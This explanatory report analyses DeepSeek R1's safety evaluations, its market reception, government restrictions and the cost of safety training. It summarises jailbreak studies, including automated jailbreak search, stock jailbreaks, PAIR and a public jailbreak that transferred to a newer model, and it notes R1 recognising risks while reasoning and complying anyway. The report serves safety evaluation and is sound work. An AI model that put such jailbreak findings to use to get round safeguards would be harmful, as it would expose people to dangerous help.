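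CAISI also asked the models about Chinese history and politics. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic points out that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without DeepSeek's filter, so this behaviour must come from the models. DeepSeek's training had evidently shaped what its models said about politics, whether by design or through the choice of training text, but it left them easy to jailbreak with requests about crime and weapons.

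### Academic evaluations

University researchers had less to sell, and some of them published enough detail for others to check their work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) put 200 HarmBench requests to R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models with open weights, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama-Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text, judged the answers. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of harmful answers:

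| Kind of request | Requests | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 36 | 27 | 1 |

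R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3, and half of that difference comes from the 28 requests about weapons and drugs. This fits Amodei's account, though these requests were far less specialised than the ones he described. The two DeepSeek models did equally well on harassment. R1's safeguards were therefore weaker on some topics than others, and weakest on weapons and drugs, where a failure could do the most damage.

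The researchers then added jailbreaks written by R1 itself. The share of harmful answers rose to 72.5% for R1, 66.0% for V3, 76.0% for Llama and 73.0% for Gemma. Gemma's count rose from one harmful answer on the plain requests to 146. Under these attacks R1 was no worse than Llama and Gemma, whose developers had trained them for safety, although both were much smaller than R1.

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) similarly reports that DeepSeek's language models handled direct harmful requests well but failed against jailbreaks. The models produced harmful content more readily in English than in Chinese, which suggests that their safety training did not fully carry over from one language to the other. The paper also reports that R1 was riskier than V3 and that R1 shows its reasoning to the user.

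*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with a test version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released at the end of January. R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers, and its unsafe answers were more detailed. But OpenAI's service rejected 44.8% of the test requests, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so it is unknown how the model would have answered them. The test compared R1 with OpenAI's whole service, including its filter, which may account for much of the difference.

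*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) later tested R1-0528, the May update to R1. It scored 30.0% of the model's answers to 120 plain harmful requests as harmful, compared with between 4% and 6% for OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On 96 jailbreak prompts, R1-0528 failed 39.6% of the time and those three models never failed. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, failed 18.8% of the time.

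### Why the results differ

Here are the percentages of harmful or unsafe answers that the testers found for R1 and its May update:

| Tester | Version | Plain requests (%) | With jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | R1 | 30.0 | 72.5 |
| Cisco | R1 | – | 100 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 30.0 | 39.6 |
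| NIST | R1-0528 | – | 94 |

The filter makes the largest difference, so testing one company's bare model against another's filtered service compares different things. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a newer Chinese model, acknowledges that the American models kept their filters during the safety tests while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI chose this setup to match how people would run downloaded models, and warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. This is the right comparison for a business that wants to host R1 itself, but it doesn't show which company's chatbot is safer.

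Results from plain requests to the model alone are fairly consistent, between 25% and 30%. Jailbreak results range from 39.6% to 100%. The lowest and one of the highest are both for R1-0528, so the gap between them must come from how the testers attacked the model and how they scored its answers.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

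*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Cisco's program searched for a jailbreak that worked on each request, which pushes the success rate up for every model. DeepSeek attached stock jailbreaks to its questions at random, which is a weaker attack. Repeated attempts can also shrink the relative difference between models. If a single attempt works 20% of the time on one model and 2% of the time on another, the first looks ten times as vulnerable. With 20 attempts, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time on the first and 33% of the time on the second, so the first looks only three times as vulnerable.

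A test's result also depends on whether it includes a jailbreak that works well on the model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that one public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the company's V4-Pro, whose safeguards failed in 98–100% of their tests. A test without that jailbreak might have made V4-Pro look much safer.

When scoring safety tests, some judges check only whether the model refused, while others check whether the answer contains harmful detail. A vague or useless reply to a jailbreak counts as a success for the attacker under the first rule but may not under the second. DeepSeek first scored HarmBench answers with an older model, Llama-2-13B, but found the results unreliable and switched to GPT-4o.

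The choice of questions can affect a test's results as much as the choice of judge. In DeepSeek's test, R1 alone answered 65% of HarmBench requests unsafely, more than twice the 30% reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. Without R1's reasoning, DeepSeek's figure falls to 42%, or 168 of the full 400 requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* left out the 100 copyright requests. If R1 failed all 100 of those in DeepSeek's test, it failed 68 of the other 300, or 23%, so the two results may not conflict.

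Rates from different tests aren't directly comparable because the tests measure different things. The difference between Cisco's 100% in January and FlagEval's 39.6% in May, for example, doesn't show that R1 became safer. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and in almost all of them R1 did much worse than OpenAI's reasoning models.

### The testers' interests

Defenders of DeepSeek can object that nearly everyone who publicised R1's weaknesses stood to gain. Cisco and Enkrypt AI sell protection against the problem they reported, and Anthropic sells a competing model. CAISI answers to Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, who said that its evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* also quoted him calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

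The objection is reasonable, but it does not overturn the main finding, which DeepSeek also reached. DeepSeek had every reason to make R1 look safe, yet it reported a failure rate of 85.9% under jailbreaks. That is below Cisco's 100% and CAISI's 94%, but not by enough to suggest that either invented the problem. Academic researchers, who had no product to sell, also found that R1 was weak under jailbreaks.

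Some of the testers have also published results that go against their apparent interests. Cisco's figures are nearly as embarrassing for Meta as for DeepSeek. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had tested, and that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. CAISI probably would not have put that in its summary if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad. Some criticism also comes from within China. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found gaps in a later DeepSeek model in October 2026.

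A tester's interest is more likely to affect its headline and its choice of comparison models. Cisco's post focuses on R1's 100% attack success rate, and only the chart shows that Llama's was 96%. One commenter complained that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better". CAISI compared R1 with later American models, only one of which had open weights, as far as its list shows. These choices don't make the numbers false, but they make DeepSeek look more unusual than it was in January 2025.

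### Whether cheap training weakened the safeguards

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's "cost-efficient training methods", which it listed as reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. If Cisco was right, the methods that lowered R1's cost also weakened its safeguards, and a more careful developer could not have copied the savings without the weaknesses. That would considerably strengthen the claim that cautious developers lose. However, Cisco did not test the idea. A reader who commented on its post asked how confident it was, and thought it more likely that DeepSeek had just put little emphasis on safety.

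DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 partly tests Cisco's suggestion. The two share an inexpensive base model, but without the filter, V3 failed less than half as often as R1 under DeepSeek's jailbreaks. If cheap base training had ruined the safeguards, V3 should have been as weak as R1. The cost of the later training doesn't fit Cisco's suggestion either, since DeepSeek spent less on computing to turn the base model into V3 than into R1.

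The difference between the two models is less certain than DeepSeek's figures suggest. On plain questions in 50 languages, R1 and V3 alone scored almost the same for safety, at 74.2% and 75.3%. Under the jailbreaks in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 gave only 13 more harmful answers than V3 out of 200, a gap that could easily be due to chance. V3's advantage seems to depend on the kind of attack, but neither result suggests that a cheap base model made R1 unsafe.

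The three methods Cisco named don't seem equally likely to have weakened R1's safeguards. Distillation can be set aside, since Cisco describes it as a way to make smaller models from R1, and Cisco didn't test those models.

The chain of thought made R1 look worse, accounting for 23 of the 32 points by which R1 alone trailed V3 alone on HarmBench.

Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, R1 and o1 both relied on filters more than the other models did, which DeepSeek took to be a feature of reasoning models. For o1 this was a guess, because DeepSeek couldn't see inside OpenAI's service. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) later tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek trained to reason at greater length. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.60% of the time on V3.2 and 45.33% of the time on Speciale. Even without jailbreaks, Speciale failed on 11.67% of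 requests, compared with 0.33% for V3.2. As with R1 and V3, the model trained more heavily for reasoning was less safe.

Yet V3.2 can reason too, and it resisted most of the same attacks. OpenAI also trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning, and Cisco jailbroke it about a quarter as often as R1, though OpenAI's filters may have helped. So training a model to reason doesn't have to leave it as vulnerable as R1 was.

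The explanation that DeepSeek did too little safety training fits the evidence at least as well. DeepSeek gave R1 only a short period of reinforcement learning for safety, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's failures unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. Comparing R1 with V3 can't show whether reasoning or safety training mattered more, because the two models differ in both. To find out, somebody would have to give R1 more safety training, then measure its safeguards and its reasoning.

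## What investors, users and governments responded to

R1's weak safeguards could have helped DeepSeek, hurt it or made no difference. To find out which, we need to know who reacted to the release and what they reacted to.

### The week after release

DeepSeek launched its app in the United States on 10 January 2025, ten days before it released R1. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) describes the app as running on DeepSeek-V3. Users could switch to R1 with a button labelled DeepThink, but some of the people who made the app famous may never have used R1.

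By Friday 24 January, people had downloaded DeepSeek's app about a million times from Apple's and Google's stores. By Monday morning the total was 2.6 million, according to Economy Middle East, and the app had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

That Monday, 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, fell by 16.86%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that the company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Other accounts put the loss at $593 billion or round it to $600 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom fell by 17% and Oracle, which runs data centres, by 14%, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in power companies also fell, since investors had expected data centres to buy much more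 electricity. Constellation Energy fell by 20%, according to McKenna (2025) in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*.

Companies that develop AI models did much better. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared closing prices on 24 and 27 January:

| Company or index | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0 |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1 |
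| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 |
| S&P 500, an index of large American companies | −1.5 |
| Amazon | +0.2 |
| Meta | +1.9 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, but Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet had invested in Anthropic. If investors had concluded that DeepSeek was about to ruin its more careful rivals, shares in these three companies should have fallen further than they did. The inference is loose because the stakes were small parts of very large businesses. Taboga also warns that the price changes reflect other news, since companies were reporting their earnings at the time.

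### Why investors sold chip shares

Investors probably reacted when they did because DeepSeek had become widely discussed. The timing is harder to explain as a reaction to R1's abilities or cost, because DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million figure for V3 in December and R1's test scores on 20 January. American stock exchanges were closed that day for a public holiday, but that explains only one day of the delay. Taboga attributes the rest to the download figures and outside analyses that circulated later in the week. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January.

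Their worry was that AI companies would need fewer chips. The number of chips needed depends on a simple product:

*total computing = number of tasks × computing per task*

If DeepSeek's methods reduced the computing per task to a fifth and people ran the same number of tasks, the industry would need a fifth as many chips. But people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists measure how much more by the price elasticity of demand, *η*. If prices fall in line with computing, and the number of tasks is proportional to *price^(−η)*, then total computing is multiplied by

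*f^(1 − η)*

where *f* is the new computing per task as a fraction of the old. Here is what happens when *f* is 0.2:

| Elasticity *η* | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.45 |
| 1 | × 5 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 11.2 | × 2.2 |

Investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that more efficient AI would reduce total demand for compute. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor expected the opposite. They told clients to buy Nvidia because cheaper AI would lead to the industry "wanting more compute, not less", NBC DFW reports. Economists call this outcome the Jevons paradox.

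The Cantor analysts have looked right so far. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Cheaper models probably contributed to this growth, but models also became more capable, and developers began using them as agents, which consume far more tokens.

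Nvidia's shares recovered quickly. They rose by 8.9% on 28 January, according to Nukta, but they needed to rise by 20% to reverse their 17% fall, so this recovered only about 44% of the loss. By 11 February they had regained about 90% of the loss, and Quartz reports that governments had meanwhile announced large new spending plans for AI. On 18 February the shares traded above $143, higher than before the fall (The Japan Times, 2025).

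Nvidia's shares fell again that spring, to just above $94 in April, but by then investors were also worried about American trade restrictions. The shares closed at a record $154.31 in June, according to Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that investors had misunderstood what R1 meant for chip demand (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the recovery in the share price supported his view.

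Both sides based their reasoning on computing costs, which DeepSeek had not cut by leaving out safety work. The fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore poor evidence that the market rewarded a lack of caution.

### What the uptake figures count

Downloads and usage say more about what DeepSeek gained, but each figure measures something different.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
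|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads | 2.6 million by 27 January 2025 | Installations from Apple's and Google's stores | People who used the website, and whether anyone kept using the app |
| OpenRouter traffic | 14.37 trillion tokens for all DeepSeek models, November 2024 to November 2025 | Text that users sent and models wrote through one marketplace | DeepSeek's own app and most private copies |
| Hugging Face downloads of R1 | 10.9 million by September 2025, 24.8 million by May 2026 | Requests for the model's files, including automatic and repeated ones | Copies that companies store and share internally |

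App chart rankings depend on recent downloads, so a new app can pass an established one that has far more users. In December 2024, OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users, more than 100 times the number of downloads that put DeepSeek at the top.

The OpenRouter total comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek came first among developers of open models, well ahead of Alibaba's Qwen, which had 5.59 trillion tokens. Token counts overstate how much people use reasoning models like R1, though, because a long chain of thought uses many tokens for one question.

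DeepSeek's share also fell as rivals released their own open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) put V3 and R1 at up to 75.6% of the open-model traffic they tracked on OpenRouter in June 2025, and DeepSeek at 31.1% the following January. Open models handled only about a third of all OpenRouter traffic even in late 2025, so DeepSeek's share of the total probably peaked at no more than a quarter.

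OpenRouter is also small. DeepSeek reported that its own service processed 776 billion tokens in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, more than OpenRouter handled for all developers in the week of R1's release. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, and they may differ a good deal from the people who used DeepSeek's app.

Hugging Face is the main website for downloading open models. Scientific American reported that R1 had 10.9 million downloads there in September 2025 and called it the site's most popular open-weight model. "Most popular" may refer to the "likes" users give, because some smaller models have far more downloads. In May 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 152.4 million downloads and R1 had 24.8 million, according to Lambert and Brand. R1 had the most downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters.

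Few of R1's downloads can represent individuals running it at home. Its weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight Nvidia H100s. Individuals were more likely to use the smaller distilled models. The one based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1 itself. Much of R1's spread was therefore through models that hadn't been through DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for safety.

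DeepSeek was less successful as a supplier of models for others to build on. Lambert and Brand describe heavy use of a few DeepSeek models "rather than a broad derivative ecosystem". By February 2026, 69% of new models adapted from an existing one were based on Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, in research papers relying on a single model family, Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices and Chinese models together made up 60.5%, so DeepSeek's share was at most 10.6%.

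Some derivatives of R1 attracted users. The German company TNG merged R1 with DeepSeek-V3 to make its Chimera models, and TNG's models processed 1.13 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than Moonshot's models or Google's open models.

Cloud companies quickly offered R1 to their customers. Microsoft added it to Azure on 29 January 2025, and Amazon followed the next day. This made R1 available to businesses that would never have sent data to a Chinese server. But these listings don't show how many customers used the model, and neither company had to pay DeepSeek for it.

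### Why people chose R1

Price is the easiest reason to document. Taboga lists what developers paid to use R1 and its rivals through an API, the connection that lets one program send requests to another:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | $3.00 | $15.00 |

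Answering a 1,000-token question with 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning, cost about 1.2 cents with R1 and 31.5 cents with o1-preview. Consumers could use DeepSeek's app for free, while OpenAI offered o1 only to paying subscribers.

Some businesses switched to DeepSeek to save money. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude. But price wasn't decisive for most customers. A study Taboga cites found that closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models.

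DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this forced a direct comparison with closed Western models. The licence also let cloud companies host R1 without negotiating with DeepSeek, and let organisations with confidential data run it on their own machines. No other model that matched o1 in mathematics offered this in January 2025.

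Fortune (2025) reported that users also praised the app's transparency because it showed R1's reasoning behind each answer. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly to keep the option of monitoring that reasoning.

Two of R1's attractions, its open weights and visible reasoning, also made it easier to misuse. They are the best examples of how a lack of caution helped DeepSeek. But a more cautious developer could offer both by testing a model thoroughly before publishing its weights and training it to reason more safely before showing users its reasoning.

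### Whether weak refusals attracted users

Some people may have preferred R1 because it refused less. The best evidence for this comes from roleplay, in which a user and a model act out a story or a conversation between characters. Aubakirova and colleagues report that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the traffic to open models on OpenRouter, and suggest that looser content filters were part of the appeal.

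The researchers' data can't confirm their interpretation. They never saw the conversations, only labels that software had given to a small sample, and the roleplay label covers everything from games to adult content. The labels also begin in May 2025, months after R1's release. Roleplay uses a lot of tokens and earns most users nothing, so users may have chosen models because they were cheap.

Other results in the same study count against the idea. Roleplay made up only about 33% of the traffic to Chinese open models, though its share was larger for DeepSeek's models. In May 2025, closed models handled about 70% of all roleplay traffic, compared with 8% for Chinese open models. Most people who wanted roleplay were evidently content with developers that had stricter safeguards.

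There is better evidence that R1's political refusals put people off. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions about subjects China censors. So at least one adopter thought R1 refused too much, but it was objecting to censorship.

Weak safeguards could also have kept businesses away. Microsoft said it had tested R1 for safety before offering it on Azure, and it supplied its own content filter. Azure customers could therefore get some of the protection that DeepSeek had left out of the weights, which probably made R1's poor safety training less of a deterrent. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, predicted in McKenna's article that no major American company would use DeepSeek for its AI systems, but his argument was about infrastructure, not safety.

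Nobody seems to have asked R1's users directly whether its refusals mattered to them. The app also had DeepSeek's filter, so it didn't suit anyone who wanted a model without safeguards.

### The exposed database

DeepSeek's carelessness with data caused it more visible trouble than R1's weak refusals. On 29 January, the cloud security company Wiz announced that its researchers had taken only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

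The database contained more than a million log entries, dating back to 6 January. Some held users' conversations in plain text, and others held secret keys that give programs access to a service. An intruder could have controlled the whole database and possibly broken into other parts of DeepSeek's system. Wiz did not test how far an intruder could get. It reported the problem to DeepSeek, which promptly closed the access.

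Wiz sells protection against this sort of mistake, but the failure it described was basic and unrelated to how R1 was trained or whether the model would help a criminal. Wiz contrasted such everyday failures with the "futuristic threats" that get most of the attention in AI security.

### Government restrictions

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within a month of R1's release:

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Action | Stated reason |
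|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January | Told its members not to use DeepSeek | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it stored them |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | 31 January | Told government agencies not to use DeepSeek | Risk of information leaking to China |
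| NASA | 31 January | Blocked DeepSeek on its systems | National security and privacy, as the servers were outside the United States |
| Australia's home affairs department | 4 February | Ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February | Suspended new downloads of the app | Failure to comply with data protection law |

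Italy acted after DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator allowed downloads again in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

Almost all of these reasons concern who could see users' data. The Navy's "ethical" concerns might have included R1's behaviour, but the Navy didn't explain them. No authority in the table cited jailbreaks or the risk that R1 would help someone build a weapon, even though Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate against R1 at about the same time.

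A company could avoid most of the privacy problem by running R1 on its own servers or through an American cloud. The bans therefore mainly hurt DeepSeek's app. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American senators in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app because of concerns about data security and propaganda. Microsoft continued to offer R1 on Azure.

Governments punished DeepSeek for a lack of care with data protection, which is not one of the five kinds of safety work on the model. Better data protection would probably have made DeepSeek's rise easier. President Trump treated R1 as a matter of competition and called it a "wake-up call" for American companies (DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025).

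### How rivals reacted

On 27 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes that release as a response to DeepSeek, but R1 probably did not affect its date. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman had written that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that OpenAI planned to release it in about two weeks.

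R1 may have influenced the terms on which OpenAI released o3-mini. OpenAI gave free users some access to the model, the first reasoning model it had offered them. It charged developers $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 93% less than for o1 but still twice R1's price.

OpenAI also began to show more of its models' reasoning. Altman told Reddit users that a more detailed version was coming and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". His colleague Kevin Weil said OpenAI would not necessarily show everything, because competitors could use the full reasoning to train their own models. In February, OpenAI started showing longer summaries.

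In the same discussion, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI released its first open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, that August. Taboga treats gpt-oss as part of a wider American response that also includes Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models. But Google had released the first Gemma models in February 2024, so that family didn't begin as a response to R1. In China, Baidu announced in February 2025 that it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next model.

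OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss in July to run more safety tests, but the delay does not seem to have done lasting damage. By May 2026, developers had downloaded the larger gpt-oss model 37.8 million times, compared with 24.8 million for R1, which had been out more than six months longer (Lambert and Brand). Size accounts for some of the difference, because the gpt-oss model has less than a fifth of R1's parameters and can run on a single advanced chip.

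### What DeepSeek gained

DeepSeek's clearest gain was in attention. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company, but within a week the American president had commented on it and people were searching for it on Google slightly more than for ChatGPT.

Millions of people tried DeepSeek's app, and the company became the most popular supplier of open models on OpenRouter. But closed models handled most of the traffic there in 2025, and DeepSeek's lead among open models shrank within a year. R1 also gave DeepSeek a high technical standing, but never an overall lead, since its first place on Chatbot Arena was a tie.

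The case that DeepSeek won on revenue is weak. On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published a calculation that its service would earn $562,027 in a day if it charged R1's prices for every token. That is about $205 million a year. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion, some 18 times as much. DeepSeek added that its actual income was much lower, because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and let people use the app and website for free.

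## Whether more safety work would have slowed or weakened R1

R1 brought DeepSeek attention, users and technical standing. More safety work could have reduced those gains if it had taken up computing power or staff time, made R1 less capable, delayed the release, or stopped DeepSeek from publishing the weights.

### Computing

DeepSeek could have repeated all of R1's own training, which took 41,000 GPU-hours, for about 1.4% of the total cost.

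Safety training took only a small part of those hours. DeepSeek hasn't published the share, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail for a rough estimate. DeepSeek used its safety and helpfulness reward models only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. Its collection of questions for reinforcement learning held about 80,000 on reasoning, 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, so about 8% concerned safety. Multiplying these shares gives

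*41,000 × (400 / 1,700) × (12,000 / 158,000) ≈ 730 GPU-hours*

or about $1,500 at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour.

The estimate assumes that the last stage used all 41,000 hours, which is probably too many, since that figure seems to include the first reinforcement stage. It also assumes that a safety question costs as much as a mathematical one, although a refusal is usually much shorter than a proof. However, DeepSeek saved its general questions for the final 400 steps, so safety questions may have made up more than 8% of those steps. If those steps contained no reasoning questions, the share would be 15% and the cost about $3,000. Even if every question in those steps had been about safety, the cost would have been $19,300, or 0.3% of the $5.86 million for all the final runs.

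The $1,500 excludes the work around the training. DeepSeek had to label 106,000 examples as safe or unsafe, train a reward model on them and try out different settings. At a hypothetical $1 per label, the labels alone would have cost about 70 times as much as the computing.

Testing isn't expensive to run either. If R1 wrote 2,000 tokens in reply to each of DeepSeek's 9,330 multilingual safety questions, the answers would cost about $41 at the price DeepSeek charged its customers. Paying people to write the questions and check how the answers were judged costs far more.

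So DeepSeek had little financial reason to stop at 400 steps. It stopped to limit reward hacking, so running the same stage ten times longer might not have made R1 any safer. But DeepSeek could instead have added safety examples to the fine-tuning, which needs no reward model. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples in 10 to 15 minutes with eight Nvidia H200 chips, or at most two GPU-hours. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on the same examples would take roughly as much computation, although DeepSeek would have needed many more chips to hold the whole model in memory.

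### Capability

If more safety training had lowered R1's test scores, that would have hurt DeepSeek more than the extra computing, because R1's reputation rested on those scores. The best evidence from DeepSeek itself of such a loss is its claim that R1 would have scored over 70% on Chinese SimpleQA without its safety training.

The scores for each training stage, which DeepSeek published later, partly support this. The model's score on the Chinese test fell 3.2 points during the last stage, from 66.9% to 63.7%, about half the loss DeepSeek had claimed. The claim may still be right, because the last stage also improved the model in other ways. Its score on SimpleQA, the English test that the Chinese one imitates, rose 5.2 points in that stage. If the Chinese score had risen as much, it would have reached 72.1%.

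If R1 lost these points by refusing questions, it may well have been able to answer them correctly. Scores on other tests hardly fell. DeepSeek reports 21 scores from before and after the last training stage, and 18 of them rose. Apart from Chinese SimpleQA, only two versions of the general knowledge test MMLU fell, each by 0.2 points. But the same stage included more training in reasoning and helpfulness, which could have hidden a small loss from the safety training.

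#### Experiments with more safety training

Outside researchers have tried adding much more safety training than DeepSeek did. Most worked on the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which a university can afford to retrain. They fine-tuned a model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then retested its safety and reasoning.

Safety training weakened reasoning most when the safe answers used as examples contained no real reasoning. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*SafeChain*, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 40,000 requests with safe answers written by GPT-3.5, an older chat model. Its share of safe answers to plain harmful requests rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

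Huang and colleagues got a similar result with only 1,000 examples, each with a short, fixed passage of thought followed by a refusal. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model's rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3%, but its score in graduate-level science also fell, from 55.6% to 40.4%. Qwen's ordinary chat model of the same size, which doesn't reason at length, also scored 40.4%, so on this test the safety training had removed everything the distilled model had gained from learning to reason.

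The results are much better when the examples include reasoning like the model's own. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed in *RealSafe-R1* that R1 often recognised a risk while thinking and then complied anyway. They told R1 to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and kept 15,000 of its refusals with their reasoning. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with 41,000 harmful requests and gave R1 a written policy for each kind of harm. GPT-4o graded R1's answers, and the researchers chose a varied set of 1,000 from those with full marks.

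These results are for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the table gives it relative to the lowest rate.

| Study | Safety examples | Passes through the data | Relative learning rate | Reasoning measured by | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | 1 | 1 | Average of four tests | 71.0 | 69.9 |
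| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | Average of five tests | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, with reasoning | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | Graduate-level science | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, direct refusals | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | Graduate-level science | 55.6 | 40.4 |

Three of the four experiments changed the reasoning score by little more than a point. Two of them also made the model much safer. Wang and colleagues raised its average safety score from 68.4% to 96.1%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the extra training cut the harm score for an automated jailbreak called PAIR from 0.73 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1.

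#### Why the findings conflict

*Safety Tax* concludes that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, while *RealSafe-R1* and *STAR-1* report almost no loss of reasoning ability. The form of the safety training examples explains most of the disagreement. A model trained on a thousand examples that all contain the same short thought followed by a refusal learns to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

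The strength of the training probably matters too. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Zhang and colleagues and went through their data five times instead of once. Nobody has repeated their experiment at the lower rate, so it is unknown how much of the loss this explains.

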